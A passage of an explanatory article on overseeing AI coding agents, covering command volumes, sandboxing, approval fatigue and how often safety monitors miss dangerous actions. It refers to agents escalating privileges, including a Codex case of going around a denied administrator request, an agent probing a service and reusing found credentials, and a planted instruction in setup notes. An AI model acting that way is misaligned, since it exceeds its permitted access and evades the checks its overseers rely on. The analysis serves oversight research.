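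Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, concludes that human approval was never a plausible main defence. But a team working in shifts could have done 147 hours of review in that time, though it might not have stopped much if its members had become as inattentive as Anthropic's testers.

Some of the steps also looked routine on their own, as in the hostile docker example. Package requests, for instance, were part of the permitted work. Docker points out that the reviewer should become suspicious when an agent repeatedly probes the service behind those requests and then uses the credentials it finds to enter another system.

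### 1.28 million commands in four weeks

Ordinary coding also produces more commands than people could carefully check. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports figures from BeyondTrust, which sells privilege management software. Over four weeks, coding agents on its customers' machines requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten commands per prompt. The count includes commands that never ran.

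A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 10,000 hours, or about 67 people working full time for the four weeks. A sandbox would remove most of that work. If the share of commands needing review were the same as in OpenAI's snapshot, where 720 actions in 10,000 reached the monitor, about 92,000 would be left:

commands to review = 1,280,000 × 0.072 ≈ 92,000

false alarms = 92,000 × 0.009 ≈ 830

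The 0.9% in the second line is the share of user-approved requests that OpenAI's monitor denied. At that rate, a developer would see a false alarm about once every 160 prompts, which seems tolerable. This estimate is rough because BeyondTrust's customers and OpenAI's staff probably use agents for different work.

Trent's article concludes that agents generate "order-of-magnitude more privileged activity" than the prompts behind them, but it doesn't report how many of the 1.28 million commands used sudo, changed a group or called Docker. The figures don't support that conclusion, since a count of all shell commands presumably includes many that only list a folder or run a test. BeyondTrust also sells a tool that evaluates agents' actions as they happen. This commercial interest makes a breakdown of the commands more important, though it doesn't cast doubt on the total.

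The number of commands also leaves out some of what agents can reach. In BeyondTrust's data, 85% of coding-agent users had connected at least one MCP server, a program that gives an agent access to outside tools and data. About half of the installed "skills", packages of instructions and code for agents, had arrived inside code repositories. A developer who copies a project may therefore also copy agent instructions she has never read, like the planted line in the setup notes.

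### Escalations that nobody reports

The Codex case became public because the result surprised the user, who asked about it and then posted the answer. If Codex had added him to the docker group while setting up a project, he would have seen almost nothing change and would probably not have posted about it. Published cases are therefore likely to overrepresent escalations with a visible and puzzling result. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and the cloud role that auto mode blocked is public because Anthropic chose to describe a success.

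To find out how often agents do what Codex did, a researcher would have to collect the sessions in which a machine denied an agent administrator rights while another route to them was open. The researcher would then count how often the agent stopped, asked the user or went around the refusal. Records like BeyondTrust's might supply some of this data if they also included group memberships and sudo rights. Many organizations couldn't identify these sessions from their own records because, as Trent notes, the operating system and older security tools log most of an agent's commands under the user's name.

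A monitor's misses are even harder to count, because they are among the commands it allowed. Researchers would have to take a random sample of those commands and check each one against the conversation and the state of the machine. Suppose again that 10 commands in 100,000 are dangerous and that the monitor catches 89% of them. It would then miss about one dangerous command in every 100,000, so finding ten misses would require checking roughly 900,000 allowed commands, a large part of BeyondTrust's four weeks of records. Searching only the commands that mention sudo, Docker or a group would be far quicker, but would find only the kinds of escalation researchers had already thought of.
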